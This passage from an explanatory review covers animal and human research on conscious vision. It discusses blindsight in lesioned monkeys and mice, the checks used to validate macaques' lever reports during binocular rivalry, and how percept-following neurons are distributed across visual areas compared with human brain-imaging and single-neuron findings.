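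This test avoids one weakness of the square in Cowey and Stoerig's experiment. Once the monkey had held its gaze for long enough, it would get the juice whether or not it searched, so its eye movements during those two seconds were not an answer the experimenters had taught it to give.

However, when the rectangle was in the affected field, the researchers never put the hidden area on the opposite side of the screen, because the rectangle might then have fallen outside the part of the field that the lesion affected. The monkeys therefore began from different places in the two conditions, which could have influenced where they looked afterwards.

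The conclusion also leaves the main question open, because Phillips would expect a monkey with a faint conscious impression to be uncertain and keep looking. In a statement about the study, the researchers' institute, ASHBi, describes the eye movements as a possible indicator of confidence, which is a safer description. The experiment shows that a monkey can learn from a signal where to look without being convinced that the search is over.

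In their review of this work, *How to study subjective experience in an animal model of blindsight?*, Yu, Yamaguchi and Isa (2024) stress that lesioned monkeys keep many complex abilities despite impaired awareness. These abilities make it harder to find a behaviour that requires awareness. Yu and colleagues call for more research on how awareness relates to behaviour and brain activity.

### Does the mouse model help?

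In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, published in April 2026, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues treated a mouse's run to a target as a sign of conscious vision because the mouse could have run to the central opt-out target instead.

They compared the effects of damaging or suppressing several parts of the brain, including the dorsal LGN and the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory.

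| What the researchers disrupted | Effect on the mice |
|---|---|
| V1 alone | Minor |
| Hippocampus alone, permanently | Minor |
| Hippocampus alone, temporarily | Blindsight-like behaviour |
| V1 and the dorsal LGN | Blindsight-like behaviour |
| V1 and the hippocampus, permanently | Blindsight-like behaviour |

Removing V1 was not enough, probably because surviving LGN cells can send signals directly to later visual areas, as they do in macaques. Bhatla and colleagues also propose that V1 and the hippocampus can each take over when the other is permanently lost. This could explain why people who lose the hippocampus on both sides have severe memory problems but do not become blind. Temporary suppression would have a larger effect because the brain has no time to adjust.

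The task might also depend on the hippocampus for memory rather than vision. The mouse has to remember what the central opt-out target is for and when to choose it, much as Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys had to remember what the square was for. If suppressing the hippocampus disrupts that memory, the mouse may opt out more often even though the other target looks the same as before. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the mice still use the opt-out target normally when they can clearly see the other one. Bhatla and colleagues call the vision only "putatively conscious".

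The mice partly support the macaque model, because they too can locate targets that they will not choose when they have an alternative. But the findings on the LGN are harder to reconcile. In the mice, damage to the LGN as well as V1 turned apparently normal sight into something like blindsight. In Schmid's macaques, silencing the LGN after a V1 lesion abolished the residual vision. Ajina and Bridge's patients fit the macaques better, since their blindsight also seemed to rely on the LGN.

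The superior colliculus may account for some of this difference. Few of the LGN cells thought to connect to MT survived in Isa's monkeys, but the monkeys could still use the route through the colliculus, and the mice may have relied on a similar route. The monkeys' LGN loss also means that removing V1 from an adult macaque can resemble the double lesion in the mice more than the removal of V1 alone. If LGN loss removes conscious vision, monkeys with more surviving LGN cells should be less likely to treat targets in the affected field as blanks. Researchers could test this by giving monkeys Yoshida and Isa's two tasks and later counting the surviving cells.

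## How can a monkey report rivalry, and how are its reports checked?

Cowey and Stoerig knew whether a light had come on, so they knew whether to reward a monkey for touching the square. In binocular rivalry, researchers can't check a report against what is on the screen, because both images stay there whichever one the monkey sees. If they reward a particular report, they may be rewarding a false one, and if they reward every report, they teach the monkey that any press earns a reward. Leopold (1997), in *Brain Mechanisms of Visual Awareness*, describes rivalry as an inherently "private" event, for people as well as monkeys.

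A monkey therefore has to learn what each lever means from pictures for which only one response is correct, and the researchers then have to show that it uses the levers the same way during rivalry.

Myerson, Miezin and Allman made an early attempt to test rivalry in macaques in 1981. Blake (1989) mentioned their study as progress towards methods for testing rivalry in mammals other than humans. Later researchers cite it mainly for its findings on timing. *Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998) lists it as one of several studies in which monkeys' phase lengths, divided by their average, followed much the same skewed gamma curve as people's.

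Similar timing is encouraging, but a monkey could have learned a rhythm during training. So in the 1990s, David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis, then at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, combined the timing comparison with several other checks.

### Training the monkeys

The main experiment, reported in Leopold and Logothetis (1996), *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, used two rhesus macaques. Leopold's thesis describes the training in more detail and covers a third monkey that learned the task.

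Each monkey began by pulling levers for juice. It learned to pull the left lever when a small light turned green and the right lever when the light turned red, which took a week or two. Next it learned to pull the left lever for a left-tilted grating and the right lever for a right-tilted one. The researchers never used gratings within five degrees of vertical or horizontal, so the choice was always easy. They then showed several gratings in a row, and the monkey had to respond each time the tilt changed.

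At first the monkey received juice after every correct response. This could not continue during rivalry, because the researchers would not know which responses were correct. If the juice stopped at that point, the monkey might notice that the rules had changed. So the researchers gradually made rewards less frequent, until the monkey received one large drink after a long run of correct responses. A wrong response immediately ended the run without juice.

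The researchers also trained the monkeys to handle the gradual, patchy transitions of rivalry. They faded one grating out while fading the other in, rather than switching suddenly, and the monkey had to wait to respond until the new grating was about three-quarters visible. Sometimes they showed a patchwork of both tilts, and the monkey had to leave both levers alone. Logothetis and Leopold (1995), in *On the Physiology of Bistable Percepts*, explain that this training taught the monkeys that a short period of ambiguity would resolve and stopped them from responding hastily to mixed patterns.

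The researchers introduced real rivalry only after this. In the 1996 experiment, a monkey stared at a small spot for up to 25 seconds at a time while ordinary gratings and rival pairs appeared in random order. Each rivalry period lasted 4 to 12 seconds. The monkey wore the same glasses throughout, which let the screen show each eye a different picture, and it got no signal that rivalry had begun. The gratings were small, usually about one degree across, because larger ones are more likely to break up into a patchwork.

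If the monkey pressed the wrong lever for an ordinary grating, the run ended. During rivalry, no press could count as wrong, so the monkey could press carelessly without penalty. Its training had made a habit of reporting what it saw, but the rewards did not enforce that habit during rivalry.

### Checks with a known answer

The simplest check is physical alternation, in which the grating on the screen really changes. The monkeys responded correctly more than 95% of the time. They were also quick, with median response times of 540 milliseconds in one monkey and 835 in another.

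A monkey that pressed at random could not have done this. Suppose it switched levers at a constant random rate, averaging once every 2.34 seconds, which was one monkey's average phase length during rivalry. Its chance of pressing within 900 milliseconds of a real change would be 1 − e^(−900/2340), or about 32%. It would respond in time to four changes in a row only about 1% of the time, so it would hardly ever get juice.

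Physical alternation shows that the monkeys had learned to use the levers and were paying attention. But it tests them when there is a right answer, and they might behave differently during rivalry, when there is none. Leopold and Logothetis therefore added catch trials. Soon after the monkey pressed a lever, they faded one eye's grating without warning into a copy of the other eye's, so that both eyes saw the same thing and rivalry ended.

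In some catch trials, the remaining grating matched the monkey's last report, so the monkey was supposed to do nothing. For example, if it had just reported left, both eyes now saw a left-tilted grating. These trials would expose a monkey that kept switching levers out of habit. In other catch trials, the remaining grating had the opposite tilt and the monkey had to respond at once, which would expose a monkey that had stopped watching. The monkeys were again correct more than 95% of the time.

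These trials can also expose some false reports. Suppose a monkey presses left while it sees the right-tilted grating, and the researchers then show the left-tilted one to both eyes. The monkey sees the tilt change, so it may press again when the researchers expect it to do nothing. But a monkey could pass by remembering its last press and responding only when a clear picture doesn't match it. So it could in principle press at random during rivalry and still do well on catch trials, provided it noticed when the picture became clear.

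Leopold describes watching the monkeys' performance on catch trials, which had a right answer, and sending them back to ordinary gratings when it slipped. Their performance in rivalry improved after each round of retraining. The published reports therefore come from monkeys that were retrained to keep their accuracy high. By his account, he retrained them because they made mistakes on trials with a right answer, not to make their rivalry look human.

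A monkey with only two responses would also have to misreport the transitions between seeing one image and seeing the other. In an experiment published in 1997, Sheinberg and Logothetis gave their monkeys a third response. The monkeys held down the left lever for as long as they saw a sunburst pattern and the right lever for as long as they saw a picture of a person, animal or other thing. They had to let go of both levers when the researchers showed a physical blend of the two.

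Logothetis reports that the monkeys reliably let go of the levers even when a blend filled an entire viewing period, so they had not just learned that one lever must always be down or that a clear image would always arrive if they waited. But the blends could imitate only some of what happens in rivalry. Yilmaz and colleagues' observers described 20 kinds of transition, and nobody knows how a monkey would classify all of them, so a released lever is best read as "neither image alone".

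Sheinberg and Logothetis also used flash suppression, which lets researchers predict what a viewer will see during rivalry. Researchers show an image to one eye for a second or two, then add a different image to the other eye. For the next couple of seconds, people see only the new image, although the old one is still on the screen. Reversing the order changes which image people report, even though the final pair is exactly the same. Like people, the monkeys consistently reported the new image.

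This check comes closest to providing a correct answer against which to judge a monkey's report of rivalry, but that answer comes from human reports. The monkeys might also have learned to report whichever image had just appeared, because that was usually the correct response during training. But they had also learned to let go of both levers when they saw a blend, so they should have let go if the old image had remained visible alongside the new one.

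### How long the phases last

The checks so far depend on researchers knowing or predicting what the monkey should report. They cannot do this in ordinary rivalry, but the length of the phases provides evidence there. Leopold and Logothetis compared the lengths of 2,762 phases from one monkey with those of 3,251 phases from people.

The monkey's phases were longer on average, but this means little, because average phase length varies from person to person and with the size, contrast and pattern of the images. What matters is how widely the phases spread around their average. In the gamma distribution described earlier, with shape *k* and time scale *θ*, the mean is *kθ* and the variance is *kθ*². Dividing the square of the mean by the variance removes *θ*, leaving

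*k* = (mean / standard deviation)²

Pressing a lever at random, at a constant average rate, gives a *k* of 1 because the mean and standard deviation of the waiting times are equal. The table also includes a monkey that repeats the timing it learned in training. Leopold's ordinary gratings lasted from 1 to 5 seconds, with every duration equally likely.

| | Monkey | People | Presses at a constant random rate | Presses that repeat the training rhythm |
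|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phase (ms) | 2,340 | 1,436 | Any | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation (ms) | 1,148 | 691 | Same as the mean | 1,155 |
| (Mean / standard deviation)² | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1 | 6.75 |

The monkey's figure is far from 1, so the monkey was not pressing at a constant random rate. The figure is also almost the same as the human one, but the close match is partly luck. When the researchers fitted a gamma curve to the same monkey's phases, they got a *k* of 7.2 rather than 4.2.

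The difference probably arises because the researchers divided the length of each phase by the average for its recording session before fitting the curve, whereas the standard deviation in the table includes variation between sessions. They had changed the gratings between sessions to suit the neuron they were recording, which made phases longer on some days than on others. Including this variation makes *k* smaller. If the daily averages varied by about 30%, that alone would lower *k* from 7.2 to 4.2.

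The method of fitting also affects *k*. The researchers chose the curve closest to the bars of the histogram, which need not have the same mean and standard deviation as the data. After the division, the average phase is 1 by definition, but their curve has an average of only 0.87, so it apparently matches the peak of the histogram better than the long tail. Logothetis and Leopold give another set of human data with a mean of 3,368 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2,072. The formula gives a *k* of 2.6 for these phases, while the fitted curve has a *k* of 4.3.

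Fitted values also differ greatly between people, ranging from 3.5 to 9.1 among four people in Leopold's thesis. The researchers found no significant difference between the monkey's value and the human average, but people vary so much that only a very unusual monkey would fail this test. Even a monkey that had only memorised the rhythm of its training would pass, because its *k* of 6.75 is well within the human range.

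The full shape of the distribution is more informative. If a monkey repeated the training rhythm exactly, none of its phases would be shorter than one-third or longer than five-thirds of the average, and its histogram would be flat between those limits. The real monkey's histogram had a peak and a long tail, and the gamma curve accounted for about 93% of its variation. But a monkey would probably remember the rhythm imprecisely, which would blur the edges of the flat histogram and make it more hump-shaped.

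The researchers also asked people to ignore the picture and press the levers at random. The intervals between their presses differed significantly from a gamma distribution. This suggests that people cannot easily reproduce the timing of rivalry by pressing at random, but it does not show what a monkey would do after months of training with a particular rhythm.

Even a perfect match would not show that the monkey experienced the alternation. Gamma-shaped timing can arise whenever a switch has to wait for several random events, and it also occurs in much simpler animals. *Perceptual rivalry across animal species* (Carter, van Swinderen and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments on fruit flies held in place while they tried to fly. When the flies faced two overlapping patterns, they alternated between steering by one and by the other, with timing much like that of human rivalry, even when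 both patterns were in front of the same eye.

### Changing the contrast in one eye

Leopold considers the contrast test stronger evidence than the phase lengths. The test relies on an odd feature of human rivalry that the Dutch researcher Willem Levelt described in the 1960s. When the image in one eye becomes stronger, for example through higher contrast, people see it for a larger share of the time, mainly because the other image's appearances become shorter. The stronger image's own appearances last about as long as before.

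Suppose two equally strong gratings, one shown to each eye, each dominate for 2 seconds at a time. If researchers weaken the left eye's grating, it might still dominate for about 2 seconds at a time, while the right eye's grating dominates for 4. The left eye's grating then dominates for a third of the viewing time instead of half, mainly because the unchanged grating dominates for longer.

When Leopold and Logothetis kept one eye's grating at full contrast and varied the contrast of the other, the monkey's phases changed in the same way as people's. Leopold found the effect in two monkeys and a human volunteer. In the later experiment with pictures, blurring an image had a similar effect to lowering its contrast, and monkeys and people again showed the same pattern.

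A monkey could hardly have learned from its training to keep to one lever longer when the grating in the other eye was faint. The researchers chose when the ordinary gratings changed, and nothing rewarded the monkey for doing this. A simple rule such as "stay longer with a stronger image" wouldn't explain the result either. Under that rule, the variable grating's contrast would affect the length of its own phases, while the phases of the full-contrast grating would stay the same.

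The contrast test also lets researchers compare a monkey with itself. They can change the contrast and see whether the monkey's reports change in the predicted direction, whereas the timing comparison requires them to decide how closely a monkey should resemble an average person. This matters because individuals differ even when the contrasts are equal. Many people see one eye's image for longer than the other's, and Leopold found such differences in his monkeys too.

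### Could a monkey pass without reporting what it sees?

The table shows how three monkeys with different habits would do. The first always presses at a constant random rate, and the second always repeats the training rhythm. The third is harder to detect because it responds correctly whenever there is a right answer and repeats the training rhythm only during rivalry.

| Check | Random presses throughout | Training rhythm throughout | Training rhythm only during rivalry |
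|---|---|---|---|
| Physical alternation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Catch trials | Fails | Fails | Passes if it notices that rivalry has ended |
| Mixed images | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Spread of phase lengths | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Flash suppression | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| Contrast in one eye | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The third monkey would need to recognise when rivalry began. It might be able to, since it could use the patchy transitions to tell rivalry from ordinary gratings, and it would then lose no juice by pressing in a rhythm. High accuracy on ordinary gratings cannot rule out this strategy, however many trials the researchers run.

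Flash suppression would probably detect a monkey that was pressing levers to a memorised rhythm. When the new image appeared and rivalry began, this monkey would wait for the next beat, whereas a monkey reporting what it saw would respond promptly. The contrast test would also detect this, because a memorised rhythm would not vary with the strength of the gratings. The 1996 experiment did not use flash suppression to check lever presses, so its evidence against a memorised rhythm comes mostly from the contrast test.

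The monkey might instead see both images all the time and report whichever one it is attending to. Its reports might then alternate irregularly, and a stronger image might attract its attention more often. The mixed images are the best evidence against this, because the monkeys had learned to leave the levers alone when they could see both patterns. If rival images had looked like mixed ones to them, they should have left the levers alone most of the time.

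That result also makes it unlikely that the monkeys were reporting whatever their visual systems were processing. In people, the brain continues to process a suppressed image. After looking at tilted lines for a while, people see upright lines as tilted the other way. Logothetis describes experiments in which this aftereffect was just as strong when rivalry had hidden the tilted lines for part of the time. If monkeys' brains do the same, they were processing both images while the monkeys reported only one, so the reports must have depended on something that separates the dominant image from the suppressed one.

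From the similarity between the monkeys' results and people's, Logothetis concludes that the mechanisms of rivalry are probably the same in both species, and that the monkeys "did indeed perceive the usual alternations experienced by humans". The checks support the first conclusion well. They support the second if "perceive" means that one image at a time determined the monkey's trained response, as one image at a time determines what a person reports.

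Experiments with ambiguous images use the monkey's report as the measure of its perception, so any conclusion about its neurons depends on that report being accurate and reliable. For this reason, *Measuring subjective visual perception in the nonhuman primate* (Leopold, Maier and Logothetis, 2003) recommends combining several methods of checking the report. This makes sense because each can miss errors that another would catch. Researchers have also used eye movements to infer which image a monkey sees, without requiring a lever press.

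Their argument is about whether a report is truthful, however, and they assume that there is an experience to report when they describe the animals "as they experience well-defined visual percepts". The argument for blindsight in monkeys rests on the same assumption about the normal half of the visual field. If a monkey's visual system alternated between the images just as ours does, and the winning image controlled the levers, the monkey would pass every one of these checks even if it experienced nothing.

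## Which neurons follow the reported percept?

Once researchers trust a monkey's lever presses during rivalry, they can compare the presses with the firing of single neurons. The two images stay the same throughout. A neuron is percept-following if it fires more when the monkey reports one image than when the monkey reports the other.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues found few neurons that follow the reported percept in the first cortical areas of the visual pathway and many in the last ones. But later experiments showed that a neuron can follow the percept with one pair of images and not with another. Brain imaging in people seemed to contradict the monkey results, because it showed strong effects of rivalry in V1 and even in the LGN.

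### Recording a neuron during rivalry

Before testing a neuron with rivalry, Leopold and Logothetis had to find out what made it fire. While the monkey kept its gaze on a spot, they used a bar of light to find the neuron's receptive field, the small patch of the scene to which it responds. They then showed gratings at different tilts, to each eye separately and to both together. From its responses, they learned which tilt made the neuron fire most, called its preferred tilt, and whether signals from one eye or both could drive it.

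During rivalry, the researchers showed one eye the neuron's preferred grating and the other eye a grating at right angles to it. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second when the monkey sees only a right-tilted grating and 10 times a second when it sees only a left-tilted one. If the neuron follows the percept, its rate during rivalry should rise when the monkey pulls the lever for "right" and fall when it pulls the lever for "left". If the neuron responds only to what is on the screen, its rate should be the same whichever lever the monkey pulls.

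Because neurons fire irregularly, the researchers lined up the recordings from many lever presses and averaged them. In neurons that followed the percept, the firing rate usually changed before the press, as expected when a monkey takes half a second or more to respond.

The researchers showed the preferred grating to each eye equally often, so a neuron whose firing only tracked one eye would not be counted as following the percept. They also left out periods when the monkey's gaze had drifted too far. The average receptive field in V1 and V2 was only about half a degree wide, so a small eye movement could shift the grating off it and change the neuron's firing without any change in what the monkey saw.

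### Counting neurons from the LGN to the temporal lobe

In 1996, Lehky and Maunsell found that the activity of LGN neurons in alert monkeys did not rise and fall while the animals viewed moving rival gratings. Yet the LGN seems a natural place for the two eyes' images to compete, because each of its layers receives signals from one eye, the maps in neighbouring layers line up, and V1 sends many signals back to it.

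Those monkeys only had to keep their gaze still, so the researchers could not compare neural activity with reports of what they saw. In a later experiment, described in *Neural activity in the visual thalamus reflects perceptual suppression* (2009), two macaques reported whether they saw a bright patch that sometimes vanished from view while it was still on the screen. LGN neurons fired at the same rate whether or not the patch was visible to the monkeys. Neurons in the pulvinar, the structure that monkeys with V1 lesions come to depend on for eye movements, changed their firing with the patch's visibility.

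Leopold and Logothetis recorded 101 cortical neurons from two monkeys. They could not separate V1 from V2 without examining the brain tissue, so they counted the two areas together and estimated that about half of the neurons in this combined group came from each. The table also includes results for MT from Logothetis and Schall (1989), and for the inferotemporal cortex and neighbouring superior temporal sulcus from Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997).

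| Area | Rival images | Percept-following neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LGN | Moving gratings | None found |
| V1 and V2 | Gratings of different tilt | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| V4 | Gratings of different tilt | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| MT | Patterns moving in different directions | About 43% |
| Inferotemporal cortex and superior temporal sulcus | A sunburst and a picture of a person, animal or other thing | About 90% |

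The trend is striking, but some samples are small. If the 33 neurons from V1 and V2 were a random sample, the true share in those areas could plausibly be from about 9% to 34%. For V4, the range is about 28% to 50%, so the ranges overlap. Later work supports the low figure, at least for V1. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues, 2014) found an effect at 88 of 364 V1 recording sites, or 24%, in awake monkeys tested with flash suppression.

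The images also differed between areas. The researchers used gratings in V1 and pictures in the temporal lobe because neurons in each area respond best to those images. In any area, a face and a sunburst might produce larger changes in firing than two tilted gratings would, so the images may explain some of the difference between areas. The fairest comparison is between V1/V2 and V4, where the same monkeys viewed the same kind of gratings, and the ranges for those areas overlap.

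Percept-following neurons also differed in how they responded. Of the 26 in V4, 12 fired more when the monkey reported seeing their preferred grating, and six fired more when that grating was suppressed. The other eight had no preferred tilt when both eyes saw the same grating, but their firing still changed with the monkey's reports during rivalry. So only 12 of the 68 V4 neurons, or 18%, responded as would be expected if their firing represented the image the monkey saw. In V1 and V2, three of the six percept-following neurons preferred a tilt and none fired more when it was suppressed, so the corresponding share was three of 33 neurons, or 9%.

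Neurons in the temporal lobe responded much more uniformly. Logothetis describes one that responded to a face in profile. During rivalry between the face and the sunburst, it fired only when the monkey reported the face. Another neuron did the same in flash suppression. None of the neurons in these areas fired only when their preferred image was suppressed.

### Where does the brain settle the competition?

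Before these recordings, a leading theory placed the competition in V1, among neurons that receive signals from only one eye. Neurons for the left eye and neurons for the right eye would inhibit each other, and only the winning eye's image would reach later areas.

Leopold and Logothetis raised three objections. First, almost all of the neurons they recorded that responded to only one eye fired as usual during suppression, and all but one of the percept-following neurons responded to both eyes. Second, percept-following neurons were more common in V4 and MT than in V1 and V2, where the two eyes' signals first meet. Third, most neurons in all these areas continued to respond to their preferred image while it was suppressed, which the later areas could not have done if V1 had blocked that image.

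The first objection is now weaker. In later flash-suppression recordings from more than 500 V1 neurons, neurons that responded mainly to one eye were as likely to follow the percept as neurons that responded to both. The third objection does not depend on whether neurons respond to one eye or both, and it is consistent with the human aftereffects described earlier, which rivalry does not weaken.

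An experiment with people gives another reason to doubt that the eyes compete. Logothetis and his colleagues showed a left-tilted grating to one eye and a right-tilted one to the other, and swapped the gratings between the eyes every third of a second. If one eye had dominated, viewers would have seen the tilt flip three times a second. Instead they saw one tilt for 2.17 seconds on average before seeing the other, even though the tilt they were seeing switched eyes about six times in that period.

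Other human results do favour competition between the eyes. When researchers move a suppressed image into the eye that is currently dominant, it becomes visible at once. A test spot shown to the suppressed eye also has to be about three times as strong as usual for people to detect it, even if it looks nothing like the suppressed image. Logothetis replies that people lose about as much sensitivity with ambiguous pictures that both eyes see. In the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, for example, they are worse at judging the tilt of a line when it falls on whatever they currently see as background.

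He concluded that the competition is between representations of the two images, each spread across several areas. V4 and MT seemed the most likely places for it, because they were the only areas where he and his colleagues had found neurons that fired more when their preferred image was suppressed. These neurons might be part of a mechanism that keeps the suppressed image from being seen. Such a mechanism could also explain why strengthening one image mainly shortens the periods when the other is seen.

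The temporal lobe had no such neurons, and nearly all of its neurons followed the percept. Logothetis took this to mean that the region handles images after the competition between them is over, and that activity there "might indeed be the physiological correlate of conscious perception".

Because the temporal lobe sends signals back to earlier areas, including V1, the counts alone cannot show whether a percept-following neuron in V4 takes part in the competition or only responds to the result. They also cannot show that any of these neurons produce the monkey's percept. To test that, as Logothetis acknowledges, researchers would have to stimulate or silence the neurons and see whether the monkey's reports changed.

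Human studies have not settled the question either. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Each image produced a brain response at its own frequency, so the researchers could follow the two separately. Responses in V1 and well beyond it, especially on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, changed as each image became dominant or suppressed. According to the paper, it is unresolved where the two representations alternate.

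### The same neuron with different images

Percentages such as 18% and 90% suggest that each area contains a fixed group of neurons that follow the percept. Logothetis proposed in 1998 that only a subset of the neurons that respond to an image might be responsible for seeing it consciously. If so, researchers could look for what distinguishes that subset, such as its layer of the cortex or where it sends its signals.

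Maier, Logothetis and Leopold (2007), in *Context-dependent perceptual modulation of single neurons in primate visual cortex*, tested whether the same neurons in MT always follow the percept. They expected this to be the case, but found that even small changes to the images altered which neurons followed it. They concluded that nearly all neurons in MT that respond to the relevant features can help to resolve the conflict, depending on the fine details of the images.

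If every neuron in MT had a 43% chance of following the percept with any given pair of images, independently of the other pairs, an experiment with one pair would find that about 43% of neurons follow the percept. After five pairs, 1 − 0.57⁵, or about 94%, would have done so at least once. Real neurons are unlikely to be this changeable, but the example shows that we can't work out from one pair how many neurons are able to follow the percept.

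By the same reasoning, if each V1 neuron had an 18% chance of following the percept with each pair of images, about 63% would follow it at least once in five tests. The trend from V1 to the temporal lobe would still be real, because fewer V1 neurons would follow the percept with any one pair. But it would reflect how strongly each area is involved with particular images rather than identify a special class of "consciousness neurons".

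### Why did human brain imaging disagree?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the blood-oxygen signal, which changes when blood flow to active brain tissue increases. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception*, by Polonsky, Blake and colleagues, volunteers in a scanner viewed a high-contrast grating with one eye and a low-contrast grating with the other. V1 responds more strongly to higher contrast. Its signal rose when the high-contrast grating became visible and fell when the low-contrast one did, as expected if V1 follows the percept, and these changes were large.

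Two other groups found very large effects of rivalry in the human LGN, where single neurons in monkeys had shown none. Boynton (2011), in *Spikes, BOLD, Attention, and Awareness*, sets out four possible reasons for such disagreements:

1. The blood-oxygen signal may follow the local field potential more closely than it follows firing. The local field potential is the slow change in voltage around an electrode, and it largely reflects the signals that nearby neurons receive rather than those they send. Signals from higher areas might alter the field potential without altering the firing.
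2. The scanner may pick up activity that arrives later, once higher areas have sent signals back.
3. The scanner combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so it may detect an effect too weak to see in any one of them.
4. There may be no real disagreement, because differences in experimental design and interpretation may have hidden small but reliable effects on firing.

A difference between species is another possible explanation. To test these explanations, researchers needed to record several signals from the same animals during the same task.

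### Several signals from the same monkeys

The researchers used generalised flash suppression, a task that can make an object vanish completely from view. In the version described in *Search for Information-Bearing Components in Neural Data*, a monkey looked at a central point while a red disk appeared. After 1.4 seconds, a cloud of small moving dots appeared around the disk. On some trials, the dots made the disk disappear from the monkey's perception, although it was still on the screen. The monkey released a lever if the disk vanished and otherwise held it. The researchers could then compare "visible" and "invisible" trials in which the screen had shown exactly the same thing.

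Wilke, Logothetis and Leopold (2006), in *Local field potential reflects perceptual suppression in monkey visual cortex*, recorded from V1, V2 and V4 while monkeys did a task of this kind. They split the field potential into slower and faster rhythms. The strength of the slower rhythms correlated more closely with whether the monkey saw the target than the faster rhythms or the neurons' firing did. The faster rhythms, between 30 and 50 cycles a second, also changed when the monkey stopped seeing the target, but much more in V4 than in V1 or V2.

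That result made Boynton's first explanation plausible, but the study did not measure the blood-oxygen signal. Maier, Wilke and colleagues measured both this signal and the electrical ones in V1 of two monkeys (*Divergence of fMRI and neural signals in V1 during perceptual suppression*, 2008).

| Signal in V1 | When the target really appeared or disappeared | When the target vanished only from view |
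|---|---|---|
| Blood-oxygen signal | Changed strongly | Fell |
| Slow rhythms in the field potential | Changed strongly | Fell |
| Fast rhythms in the field potential | Changed strongly | No change |
| Firing of neurons | Changed strongly | No change |

The scanner and electrode measurements matched when the screen changed but differed when only the percept changed. So a monkey's V1 can produce the result seen in people and the result seen in monkeys at the same time, depending on which signal researchers measure. The conflict between the human and monkey results can therefore be explained without a difference between species.

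The findings favour Boynton's first explanation. They count against the fourth, because the design was the same for every signal. They do not exclude the third, since a change too small to detect in the recorded neurons might still add up across millions of neurons. But such a change should then also have added up in the fast rhythms, which reflect many neurons too, and the fast rhythms did not change.

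The task differs from rivalry, however, in which two images compete for the same place. Here the dots surround a target that has no competing image at its own location. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* nevertheless applies the result to the dispute about rivalry in the LGN, and argues that neither the task nor the species can explain why scanner and electrode results differ so widely.

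We also do not know what the slow rhythms in V1 represent. In the 2009 thalamus experiment, slow rhythms in the LGN and the pulvinar weakened when the patch vanished from view, but only if the monkeys were reporting what they saw. Pulvinar neurons still changed their firing when the monkeys simply watched. If the slow rhythms in V1 behave the same way, part of the blood-oxygen signal in human studies may come from the act of reporting.

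These results make it risky to compare a human brain scan with a recording from a monkey's neuron. If a study finds that "V1 activity" follows the percept, the signals V1 receives from elsewhere may be changing while the signals it sends to later areas stay much the same.

### V1 under anaesthesia

The small effect on firing in V1 raises a different problem. Bahmani and colleagues repeated the flash-suppression test in two monkeys under general anaesthesia, comparing trials that began with different images but ended with the same pair. An awake monkey would see a different image in each case, but the anaesthetised monkeys presumably saw nothing.

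Under anaesthesia, 20 of 31 V1 sites still responded differently to the two orders. This difference was 28% as large as the one produced by physically changing the image, compared with 25% in the two awake monkeys. The researchers suggest that the effect arises within V1 or other early visual areas and does not depend on the higher areas that anaesthesia suppresses.

The effect appeared at 65% of sites in the anaesthetised monkeys and 24% in the awake ones. The anaesthetised monkeys viewed large images that the researchers had chosen to produce the biggest possible difference in firing, while the awake monkeys viewed small gratings, so the higher percentage does not show that anaesthesia strengthens the effect.

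Flash suppression also has a weakness that ordinary rivalry lacks. Neurons respond less to an image that has been on for a while, so the older image evokes a weaker response whether or not the monkey sees it. In awake monkeys, a simple model of this decline explains only part of the effect.

Still, the result limits what researchers can conclude from a V1 neuron that follows the percept. If the neuron's firing differs in the same way when the animal is unconscious, that difference cannot be enough for conscious sight. It may be an early step in the competition that usually decides what an awake monkey sees. Bahmani and colleagues did not test the temporal lobe, where many more neurons follow the percept, and follow it more strongly.

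Work on mice also suggests that signals from the two eyes conflict at an early stage of visual processing. In *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*, published in 2026, researchers showed a neuron's preferred grating to one eye and a flashing patchwork of shapes to the other. The patchwork weakened responses to the grating in early visual areas. In people, such a patchwork can hide an image for a long time, but weaker responses in a mouse do not show that the grating disappeared from its view.

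### Single neurons in people

The best way to compare the two species is to record the same kind of signal in both. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy, and researchers can use these electrodes to record single neurons while the patients look at pictures. Most of the electrodes reach areas deep in the brain. Hesse and Tsao (2020) cite a 2018 study of this kind, in which neurons in the medial temporal lobe and the frontal cortex changed their firing with the percept patients reported during rivalry.

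In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) used five small grids of electrodes in four patients to record from a region much closer to the ones studied in monkeys. The lateral occipital complex is on the outer surface at the back of the brain and responds to shapes and objects.

Three of the patients took a flash-suppression test with pictures of a face and a place. Of 36 neurons that responded more to the face, 23 (64%) fired more when the face became visible. Of 16 neurons suited to testing the opposite change, 11 (69%) fired less when the place replaced the face in the patient's view. These shares fall between those for V4 and the temporal lobe in monkeys, roughly as one would expect for this region.

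Nearly all of these neurons, including 35 of the 36 in the first group, changed their firing less in flash suppression than when the picture on the screen really changed. Yet the patients said they could no longer see any trace of the suppressed picture. The neurons' firing therefore depended partly on what the patients saw and partly on a picture that was present but invisible to them. In the medial temporal lobe, by contrast, about two-thirds of neurons follow the percept in an all-or-none way.

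For rivalry, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from the neurons' firing whether a patient was looking at the face or the place. They then applied it to the firing while both pictures were present. On three of the grids, about 1.5 seconds before the button press, the program could identify the picture the patient was about to report. A fourth grid did not give this result, and the researchers left out the fifth because that patient could not tell the two pictures apart during rivalry.

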